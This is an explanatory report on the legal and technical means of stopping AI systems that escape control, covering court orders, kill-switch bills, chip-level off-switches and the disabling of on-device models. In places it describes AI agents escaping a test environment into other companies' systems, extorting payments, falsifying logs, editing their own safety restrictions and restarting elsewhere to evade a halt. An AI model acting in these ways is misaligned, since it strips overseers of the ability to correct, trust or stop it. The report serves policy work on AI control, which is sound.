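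People who are free to act may still not act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a transit station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Anyone there could have pressed it without permission or special knowledge. In an AI emergency, fewer people can reach the controls, the danger is harder to recognize, and a mistaken stop does more harm.

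Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, separates the physical ability to stop a system from the legal questions of who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. If nobody has settled these questions in advance, people have to argue about them during the emergency, which delays the decision.

### Why US officials could not lawfully cut the power in time

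Colgan and colleagues argue that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power fast enough. They are considering a mid-sized emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable machines and its developer can't shut down the software. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if the AI threatened civilization.

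Colgan and colleagues imagine an emergency in which an AI agent running on leased machines has begun extracting payments, disguised as consulting fees, from organizations it broke into, and adapts faster than defenders can respond. The legal authority to disconnect the site from the grid is uncertain, and backup power could keep the machines running anyway. They conclude that if the companies involved do not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

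In US federal courts, the quickest order to stop is a temporary restraining order. A judge can issue one on the day of the request, and in urgent cases without first hearing the other side. The applicants must show that immediate and irreparable harm is likely. An order issued without notice to the other side expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. A restraining order binds the companies it names and those acting with them, so the applicants have to know who controls the machines.

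In the imagined case, investigators would first have to trace the agent from its victims to the firm, and then to the data center. The judge might also see conflicting evidence, since the victims' records would show intrusions and the firm's falsified logs would show none. The hearing could be the shortest part of the process. The agent does its damage over several weeks, so a court order might still prevent much of the harm, but it would probably come too late against a system that could restart elsewhere within hours. Perez similarly finds that courts and agencies can stop a system once its harm is visible, but are much weaker against a catastrophe that unfolds before they can build a record.

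### The order that stopped Fable 5

The export-control directive of June 12, 2026 shows that the US government can get a commercial model withdrawn within a day. Users lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the written order reached Anthropic.

This doesn't refute the Brown argument, which is about electrical power and a system its developer can't stop. The government knew which company to call, and Anthropic had working controls over the model and partners willing to help. Anthropic disputed the order but complied, so nobody found out how long it would have taken to overcome a refusal.

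An export-control order would also be a poor way to stop the agent on leased machines. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, so a US firm whose American staff ran an agent in a US building could perhaps have complied without switching anything off.

The directive is unpublished and the government has not stated its legal basis, according to Perez. An executive order signed a week earlier recognized the risks of advanced AI and agents but did not specify who could order a halt. Anthropic argued that the way around Fable 5's safeguards was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Such a process might have shortened the hours of argument before the written order, but it could also have given Anthropic more formal grounds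 to object.

Aviation regulators have a standing power of this kind, which Perez includes among the precedents. In March 2019, days after a second fatal crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft were near-identical copies operated by several companies, like instances of a widely used AI model. But there is no register of AI instances comparable to the one aviation authorities keep for aircraft.

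### What lawmakers would require companies to build

Laws can also require companies to have a physical means of stopping. Congress did this for interstate railroads in 1893, when it required brakes that let the engineer control the train's speed. Perez found in October 2026 that no US law specific to AI gives officials the power to halt a running system. Lawmakers have proposed several such laws. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom took up the idea in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

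| Instrument | Required ability, and who must have it | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Large AI companies must be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down | Government must issue the rule within 90 days of enactment | Introduced July 23, 2026; not enacted |
| Executive Order N-9-26 (California) | None yet; the order asks for advice on requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models | Advice due November 16, 2026 | Signed September 18, 2026; advice published November 18 |
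| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of very large models must be able to carry out a "full shutdown" | Before training begins | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems must include a "stop" button or similar procedure | Before the system goes on the market, once the rule applies | Law since 2024; high-risk rules start later than most others |
| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 (South Korea) | Emergency shutdown of intelligent information services | When a government agency requests it | In force |

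The AI Kill Switch Act treats ending user access and stopping inference as separate abilities, a distinction the Fable 5 directive did not make. But the bill doesn't define "shut down" or set a deadline for it. After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users and confirm it had obeyed, all "as soon as practicable". It could ask the government to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

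The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, defined a full shutdown more clearly. It meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of any copies of the model or its derivatives that the developer controlled. This would have included the checkpoint that OpenAI found days after it believed the whole family was down, but not copies outside the developer's control, such as the licensed agent in the Brown example.

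The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It covers companies that operate a model developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would settle the details, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Act would probably not cover the mid-sized firm in the Brown example, or its landlord, network carriers or utility. An order could go to the developer, but the developer could not carry it out unless CISA's rule led developers to build a shutdown control into licensed copies.

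Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism only partly applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain working controls and the government to check that they had done so. But the bill would add no power over buildings, networks or the grid, and it would still depend on private companies to cooperate, as DW reports in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

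The bill's penalties might not guarantee that cooperation. After notice and a hearing, the government could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it ignored an order, or at most $7.3 billion a year. A company with more annual revenue than that from the model could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. Its profit from the model would be smaller than its revenue, however, and the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

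Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 among the proposals to require AI kill switches. It may be the same bill as Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency shutoff, according to Mark's *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026). In September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, and the Senate blocked the attempt, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One senator's objection is enough to block such a request, so the result doesn't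 show how a majority would vote.

### California's second attempt

Newsom rejected a kill switch requirement when he vetoed SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Two years later, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, he issued an executive order asking state agencies whether such a requirement would be technically feasible and effective. He also raised the idea of having independent organizations continually verify that the switch works.

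The resulting recommendations go further than the order. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut down their models.

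Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on a shutdown law. On December 7, lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Independent verification may take longer, because the state has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers.

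A California power to order AI stopped could reach well beyond the state's own data centers. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. An order to one of them could stop instances it controls in Virginia or Ireland, whereas an order to shut down one data center affects only the machines inside it.

### Stop buttons in Europe and South Korea

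The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stop them in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Organizations that use a high-risk system must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

These duties apply to a system in a particular use, so they don't require halting the model behind it. If an employer presses the stop button on a hiring tool, the tool stops screening that employer's applicants, but the model may still be answering requests from thousands of other customers on the same chips. Perez also objects that the Act doesn't settle who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may restart.

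South Korea's emergency shutdown operates only when a government agency requests it, so the time before a halt includes the time the agency takes to learn about the problem and decide to act. Perez finds that the law provides no institutional means of carrying out the shutdown.

### Deciding that control has been lost

An order also needs a trigger, and officials may disagree about whether an AI is out of control. Colgan and colleagues use the definition from a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman, Wu and colleagues. Loss of control means that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from deliberate misuse and ordinary breakdowns, in which officials can order an owner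 to act.

Real cases may not divide so neatly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had an owner, OpenAI, which could act once it understood what was happening. But OpenAI noticed late, and no official could have sent it an order before someone connected it with the attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act's definition is broader than RAND's in one respect. A model that pursues an unintended goal, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission, could justify an order even if no catastrophe seemed likely. But the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses.

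In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal cybersecurity test, a company could claim that this exclusion applied. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The published text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

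Reporting deadlines are also too long for an emergency halt. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's recommendations would shorten the state's own limit for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Even 48 hours is longer than the 10 or 20 hours in which the system in the earlier example could start again elsewhere. Authorities would need a much earlier warning from the company or a victim to decide in time.

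Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. An order to stop would not help in the impossible cases, because no one who received it could carry it out. Those cases call for limiting in advance what an AI could attack. Gruetzemacher argues that existing research focuses almost entirely on preventing a loss of control and neglects what to do afterward.

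### The British argument over data centers

British members of Parliament have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations letting a government minister order data centers, or AI systems running in them, to be shut down as a last resort in an emergency. The government has not endorsed the amendment, and the House of Commons had not considered it when A-Team Insight described it.

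Supporters want the government to be able to intervene if an AI threatens security or public safety. A-Team Insight accepts that this could work against a system concentrated on British machines. An order to the data center operator, and perhaps to the cloud provider, could stop a training run or suspend an inference service. Britain would then have a power over facilities that US officials would not get from the AI Kill Switch Act.

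The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument against the switch, which was that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems created in the United States. A British order could not reach such a system on American machines.

But this is a weak reason to refuse a power that could still be used against dangerous systems running in Britain. The possible damage to other customers is a better objection. A-Team Insight warns that trading, settlement and risk-management systems may share the data center, so shutting the whole building could disrupt financial markets. The amendment would also allow a less disruptive order against the AI system alone, but the operator would need an accurate list of the machines and services involved. Without one, the minister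 might have to choose between closing the building and leaving the system running.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

To find out how often people manage to stop a harmful AI in practice, Perez examined about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies independently coded each incident, using a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. They recorded whether anything stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether it could have been stopped.

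Perez kept 1,213 incidents for analysis and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them, or about 970. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. With physical harm and agentic systems, the technical ability to stop was mostly missing. This suggests that giving officials more power to halt agents would often not be enough unless companies also had to build a working way to stop them.

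The 80 percent figure doesn't measure how often attempts to shut down a system fail, because a deepfake may have done its damage before anyone could intervene, and in many other incidents nobody may have tried. The database also depends on public reports. Staff who stop a faulty system within minutes may never tell anyone outside the company, so the share of problems that people stop could be higher than the database suggests.

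Using language models to code the incidents adds more uncertainty. Two models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, and both were given the same incident reports, so they can agree and both be wrong. A news story may clearly describe a system being switched off, but it seldom explains who had the legal authority or technical means to do it. The finding that most incidents had no stop is therefore probably more reliable than the division between legal and technical causes.

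Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. This may be because people notice a failing car or robot more easily than a biased scoring program and take it out of use sooner, rather than because autonomous systems are easier to stop.

Perez's survey of 40 laws, policies and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam found only seven with binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when operation may resume. The leading developers' own safety frameworks did not provide for halting a model that was already running.

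To address both kinds of failure, Perez recommends requiring a working means of stopping an agentic system at every site where a halt is possible, and creating an emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on. Authorities and independent evaluators would also have a right to the evidence they need to decide. The emergency power could let US officials act against an agent on leased machines without waiting for its developer. But each added control, such as an emergency power-off button, is another way to stop a system by mistake.

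## Shutdown controls built into AI chips

Software commands, network cuts and power cuts all depend on someone with access to the machines. A chip-level control is a mechanism in or attached to an AI chip that can limit or stop its operation. It could work even if the chip's owner refused to cooperate or had moved the chip to another country. Most proposals come from researchers who want to enforce export rules or treaties on AI training. Some of the proposed controls are poorly suited to the different task of halting a model that is already running.

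These controls stop a chip regardless of which model it is running. To halt one particular model, authorities would need to know which chips were running it, or stop every chip that might be.

### Commands and licenses

The simplest control is a remote command. An authority signs an order with a secret key and sends it over the network, and the chip checks the signature and disables itself. This could take seconds, but it doesn't work on a chip that is offline, so responders would need to send the command before cutting a site's network connection.

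With a license, the chip runs only while it has recent permission, and the authority halts it by not renewing that permission. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the pedal or handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prefers this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. A licensed chip stops when its license runs out, even if it is offline. The drawback is that every chip needs regular contact with the authority, either directly or through its owner, for as long as it is in use.

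A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its license expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. If a model's speed fell in proportion, one that normally writes 100 words a second would write one. Most users would stop using it, but inference would continue, so this would not be a halt.

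### Location checks, link limits and sealed cases

A location check uses signal delay to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Several servers together can narrow down the position. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

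Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart, and the check doesn't show who is renting the chip. It also relies on the chip's private key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

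A location check gives investigators a place to look for a chip, but it doesn't stop the chip from running. If the chip goes offline, they have only its last known position. To halt it, designers would have to add a region lock, which disables the chip when it can't prove that it is somewhere permitted. An offline chip with a region lock stops when its next check is overdue, as it would if its license expired.

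Limits on the links between chips are meant to prevent large training runs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry a model's text but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. Such a group could still run 16 instances of an eight-chip model at full speed. To halt inference this way, an authority would have to restrict the chips to groups too small to hold the model, which would also stop other models of that size. A fixed limit keeps working when the chips are offline, but nobody can tighten it remotely.

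A very slow outside connection, like an incomplete network cut, would make it harder to copy a model's weights to another site, but the speed limit has to be strict. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of one gigabyte per second, at which Kimi K3's weights could be copied out in about 26 minutes.

Another proposal adds a second processor that checks everything going into and out of the AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. When the license expires, the second processor blocks the chip's work, whether the chip is online or offline. If someone opens the case, the system erases its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that disable the chip permanently. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, an important advantage over controls that work only in new chips. It is still unclear how much sending all data through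 the second processor would slow the chip.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie's design is the most detailed of the proposals. It puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the chip's calculations. Each block does a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while it has permission. If even some of the blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong. Someone trying to use the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

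Each block gets its permission separately:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer uses a private key to sign a license for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.
5. If the license is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

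Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero. The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old license. It is 128 bits long, so even after tens of trillions of licenses, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10^-25. The manufacturer wires the public key permanently into the circuit, and the chip stores no secret that an attacker could extract.

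The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so a license that lasts one day on a fully busy chip would last two days on a chip working at half speed. Each new license also adds to the allowance, so the authorizer would have to refuse requests from owners trying to build up a reserve.

The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so even a brief power cut would halt the chip until the authorizer issued new licenses. Responders would not have to keep the site's power off. But an ordinary owner would also have to wait for new licenses after an accidental power failure.

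The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks, the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against tampering. Even if each block needed four times as many, the total would be only 2 percent, so space is unlikely to decide whether the design is practical.

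The design work is a bigger obstacle. Engineers would have to place thousands of blocks without delaying signals elsewhere in the chip, and check that no signal can bypass them. A flaw in the blocks could disable chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Petrie points out that chip companies routinely add ready-made circuits from other suppliers. He suggests using several kinds of block so that one weakness would not unlock the whole chip. Each kind would need its own design and testing, and only the leading chip designers could build any of them into their products.

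Petrie had earlier proposed a version that uses the chip's firmware (its basic stored software) and existing security hardware. It would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat by physical tampering. Petrie also suggests that future licenses could allow a chip to run only particular model weights. An authority could then halt one model and leave other work on the same chips running, which would make the control much more useful in an emergency.

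### What exists in 2026

Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, used published research rather than new tests to rate 20 hardware-related ways of governing AI on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A "near-term" rating means that only engineering work remains, while "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Control | Ansari's rating | What exists |
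|---|---|---|
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; speculative politically | Proposals |
| Expiring license | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to withstand a hostile owner | Nvidia chips that accept only signed firmware and can report their state |
| Location check | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Nvidia's location software, in use |
| Link limit | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside the chip | Fast links within groups of chips, but no enforced limit outside them |
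| Sealed case with a second processor | Requires R&D | A design |
| Embedded off-switch | Requires R&D | A detailed circuit design |

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) are more pessimistic about location checks. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they give hardware-based tracking their lowest grade, which means it lacks even a working prototype. The two ratings are compatible if they depend on whether the owner cooperates. A willing owner can run location software today, but nobody has shown a check that would withstand an owner determined to defeat it. Barnett and colleagues give their highest grade to data-center controls, including switches that turn off the chips. At sites that authorities can enter, these controls are more realistic than redesigning the chips.

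*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), the most relevant test from that year, simulated slowing an Nvidia A100 chip on command by restricting the memory that supplies its processors. Shrinking one part of the memory to an eighth of its size cut the speed at which a language model reads a request by 80 percent. Making that part respond eight times more slowly cut the speed at which the model writes its answer by the same amount. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The circuits needed were very small, but nobody has yet built them into a real chip.

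Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown is too drastic when other work shares the chip and people are unsure whether a threat is real. Slowing the model could also give people time to decide. In the earlier example, detection took 6 hours and the halt was complete after 14, but the system could start again elsewhere after 10. If responders slowed its chips by 80 percent at hour 6, the remaining 4 hours of work would take 20, and the system would not restart until hour 26. This assumes that all the remaining work runs on the slowed chips and that the signal to slow down reaches them, which it would not if they were offline.

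### How quickly licenses would run out

Suppose every license lasts for a time T, each chip renews when its license expires, and renewals are spread evenly over time. When the authority stops renewing, some chips have almost no time left and others nearly all of T. They run for T/2 on average, and the last one stops after T. The share halted after a time t is

t / T

With one-week licenses, 14 percent of the chips stop on the first day, half within three and a half days, and the last after a week.

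That would be too slow in the earlier example, even for a system that needed 20 hours to restart elsewhere. Detection and decision took 11 hours, which left 9 hours to carry out the halt. With one-week licenses, only about 5 percent of the chips would stop in that time. Stopping all of them in time would require licenses that last no longer than 9 hours.

But with short licenses, an accidental outage would stop many more chips. If the licensing service failed for six hours, as Facebook's network did in 2021, two-thirds of chips with 9-hour licenses would stop, compared with less than 4 percent of chips with one-week licenses. Chips that renewed halfway through each license would keep running through any failure shorter than half the license period. In a deliberate halt, however, every chip would also keep running for at least half the license period, and for three-quarters of it on average.

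Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. This is reasonable for keeping smuggled chips out of use, but it can't provide an emergency halt. A chip could have both controls, so that a remote command would stop it within seconds if it was online and an expiring license would stop it later if it was not.

### How quickly new chips would replace old ones

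Apart from the sealed case, controls built into hardware would work only in new chips. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, every new chip carried the control and nobody retired old chips, the share of total computing power with the control after n years would be

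1 − 1 / 2.5^n

This share is 60 percent after one year and 84 percent after two. If growth in sales slowed to 1.5-fold a year when the control was introduced, the share would be 53 percent after one year and 74 percent after two.

A high share can be misleading, because all the old chips would remain and could run as many instances as before. An operator trying to avoid a halt would choose them. Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3, for example, ran on 32 H100s, which nobody could refit with embedded off-switches.

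The count also starts only when the new chips go on sale. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. At the current growth rate, total computing power without controls would grow about fourfold during 18 months of development, or 39-fold during 4 years. Starting early would therefore greatly reduce the number of chips left without controls.

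### Stolen keys and accidental shutdowns

Someone who stole the authorizer's private key could issue unlimited licenses. Nobody could replace the matching public key in chips already made, so their off-switches would become useless. Petrie recommends that several independent parties should have to cooperate to sign a license, and that different batches of chips should use different keys so that one theft wouldn't unlock all of them. If every copy of a key were destroyed, the chips that depended on it would stop permanently. Keeping backups in several places makes that less likely but gives thieves more places to steal the key from.

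In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) raise the possibility that an AI could use an off-switch against other AI systems. They list this among the questions researchers still have to answer.

A fault in a licensing service could also stop work at hospitals and banks. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that use the company's chips. Petrie's design is for AI accelerators, so lawmakers could exempt the chips inside such equipment. But hospitals and banks also use AI in data centers, where their work may run on the same chips as the model that authorities want to stop.

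Longer licenses would prevent most accidents of this kind. When Google's faulty policy spread around the world in June 2025, engineers needed 40 minutes to send out the repair. A licensing service that failed for 40 minutes would stop about 0.4 percent of chips with one-week licenses, and none if the chips renewed early. Owners could also use a storage device to carry licenses to a site that was cut off. These precautions would not help if the chips themselves were faulty, and a flaw in the circuit could be impossible to repair after sale.

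### Government power and foreign buyers

A government that controlled the licenses could use them to pressure other countries or companies it disliked. Ansari considers this political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent but can't switch off a reactor from abroad.

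Some researchers would require all or most of a group of governments to approve each license. In a group of nine, a single government could stop every chip by refusing to sign if approval had to be unanimous, but it would take five refusals if a majority were enough. Renewing licenses automatically unless governments voted to stop the chips would protect owners better, but a dangerous model could keep running while governments argued. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this authority, and Petrie leaves open who should have it.

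Foreign customers might also avoid chips that another country could disable. China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed. If buyers switched to chips without a shutdown control, sales would fall and the control would cover fewer chips.

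Controls could also help sales if governments only allowed exports of chips that had them. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that a reseller with a base in Malaysia said it would adopt Nvidia's location software if that helped its customers get approval. Customers might be much less willing to accept an off-switch than location software.

### Physical tampering

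An owner with physical access to a chip can try to alter it. Ansari expects ordinary companies to try mainly software attacks, which signed firmware can largely prevent. Well-funded groups could attack the hardware of selected chips, and governments with specialist laboratories could alter individual circuits. Repeating such work on thousands of chips would be impractical even for a government, so Ansari worries more about a flaw that someone hides in the chips during design or manufacturing. To find such flaws, Petrie proposes checking the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

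Ansari argues that controls don't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as evading them costs companies more than obeying them and tampering by governments leaves evidence for inspectors to find. That standard is sensible for a treaty, but in an emergency the evidence would probably come too late.

Scale is also a problem when the goal is to halt inference, because a large model can run on few chips. Petrie wants to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips at a time, a threshold relevant to large training runs, but running Kimi K3 takes only eight of the newest chips. A group that unlocked a few dozen would be far below Petrie's threshold and could still run several instances of a large model.

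### Nvidia's position

Nvidia rejected built-in shutdown controls in August 2025, when Reber wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025). It accepts optional software, such as tools for finding or erasing a lost phone, because users can turn it off and engineers can repair it. The point about repairs is a strong objection to Petrie's design, which deliberately puts the control where nobody can change it. But optional controls are of little use against an owner who refuses to stop, since the owner can turn them off.

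Nvidia introduced location software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It uses signal delay and data that servers report to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the previously optional software mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs.

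Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Nvidia says it shows where chips are, monitors their condition and checks that nobody has altered them. These functions don't include switching chips off. The software relies on signed reports from the chips, which Nvidia supports for Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News. The older H100 can also sign reports about its own state, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't check them. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

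### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent AI chip smuggling, mainly to China. The original bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The current proposal concerns only finding the chips. A House committee's March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had gone to forbidden destinations. The department could choose signal-delay checks or accept periodic audits. Rehman objects that owners who knew when an audit was coming could move their chips beforehand.

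The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has its own location software, which makes his account easier to believe.

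On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so the Act is likely to become law if it stays in the final text. It would apply to chips shipped abroad, so it would not help find a model running on chips that never left the United States. Authorities could use it to trace chips in another country, but they would still need the owner, the cloud provider or that country's government to stop the model.

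## Disabling models on phones, computers, cars and robots

Halting models on phones, computers and other edge devices mostly depends on the channel that delivers ordinary software updates, because nobody can visit millions of homes to switch the models off.

### What runs on devices in 2026

The models that companies install on phones and computers are small. Engineers usually measure a model's size in parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Apple's standard model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion, according to Apple. AFM 3 Core Advanced, which runs on the company's most capable chips, has 20 billion. These don't all fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion needed for a request. Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January, though many are too old to run its current models.

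Google (2026) says Gemini Nano is available on more than 140 million Android devices. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, had reached only seven phone models by late August, according to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026). Google also offers Gemini Nano in its Chrome browser, where the file takes up about 4 gigabytes, according to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. That is roughly 1/390 the size of Kimi K3's weights.

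Microsoft's Phi Silica had 3.3 billion parameters at its launch in 2024, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica*. It writes and summarizes text on Windows computers without a cloud connection. Microsoft first limited it to computers with a special AI processor but has since extended it to some without one, according to Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note*.

A phone may hold one model and depend on a server for another. Apple uses a server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for complex reasoning and for agents that use tools, and runs it on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Halting that model in the data centers would end those features on every phone at once, including phones that nobody could update. App developers can also choose between Apple's local model and cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, according to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*. If a cloud model stopped, an app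 could switch to the local one if its developer had planned for that, though the app would be much less capable. Any AI feature that still works in airplane mode, with no connection, is running on the phone.

### Four ways to disable a local model

A vendor can change a setting on its server, revoke the app that contains the model, send an update that deletes the model, or disable the whole device.

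| Measure | What it needs | What happens on a device kept offline |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side setting | A connection, and software that checks the setting | The model keeps running, unless its designers made it stop when it can't check |
| Revoking an app or its certificate | A connection, and often a restart | The app keeps working, at least until its existing permission expires |
| Update that deletes the model | Power, a connection and a working update system | The model stays installed |
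| Disabling the device | The same as an update, and sometimes the phone carrier's agreement | The device keeps working |

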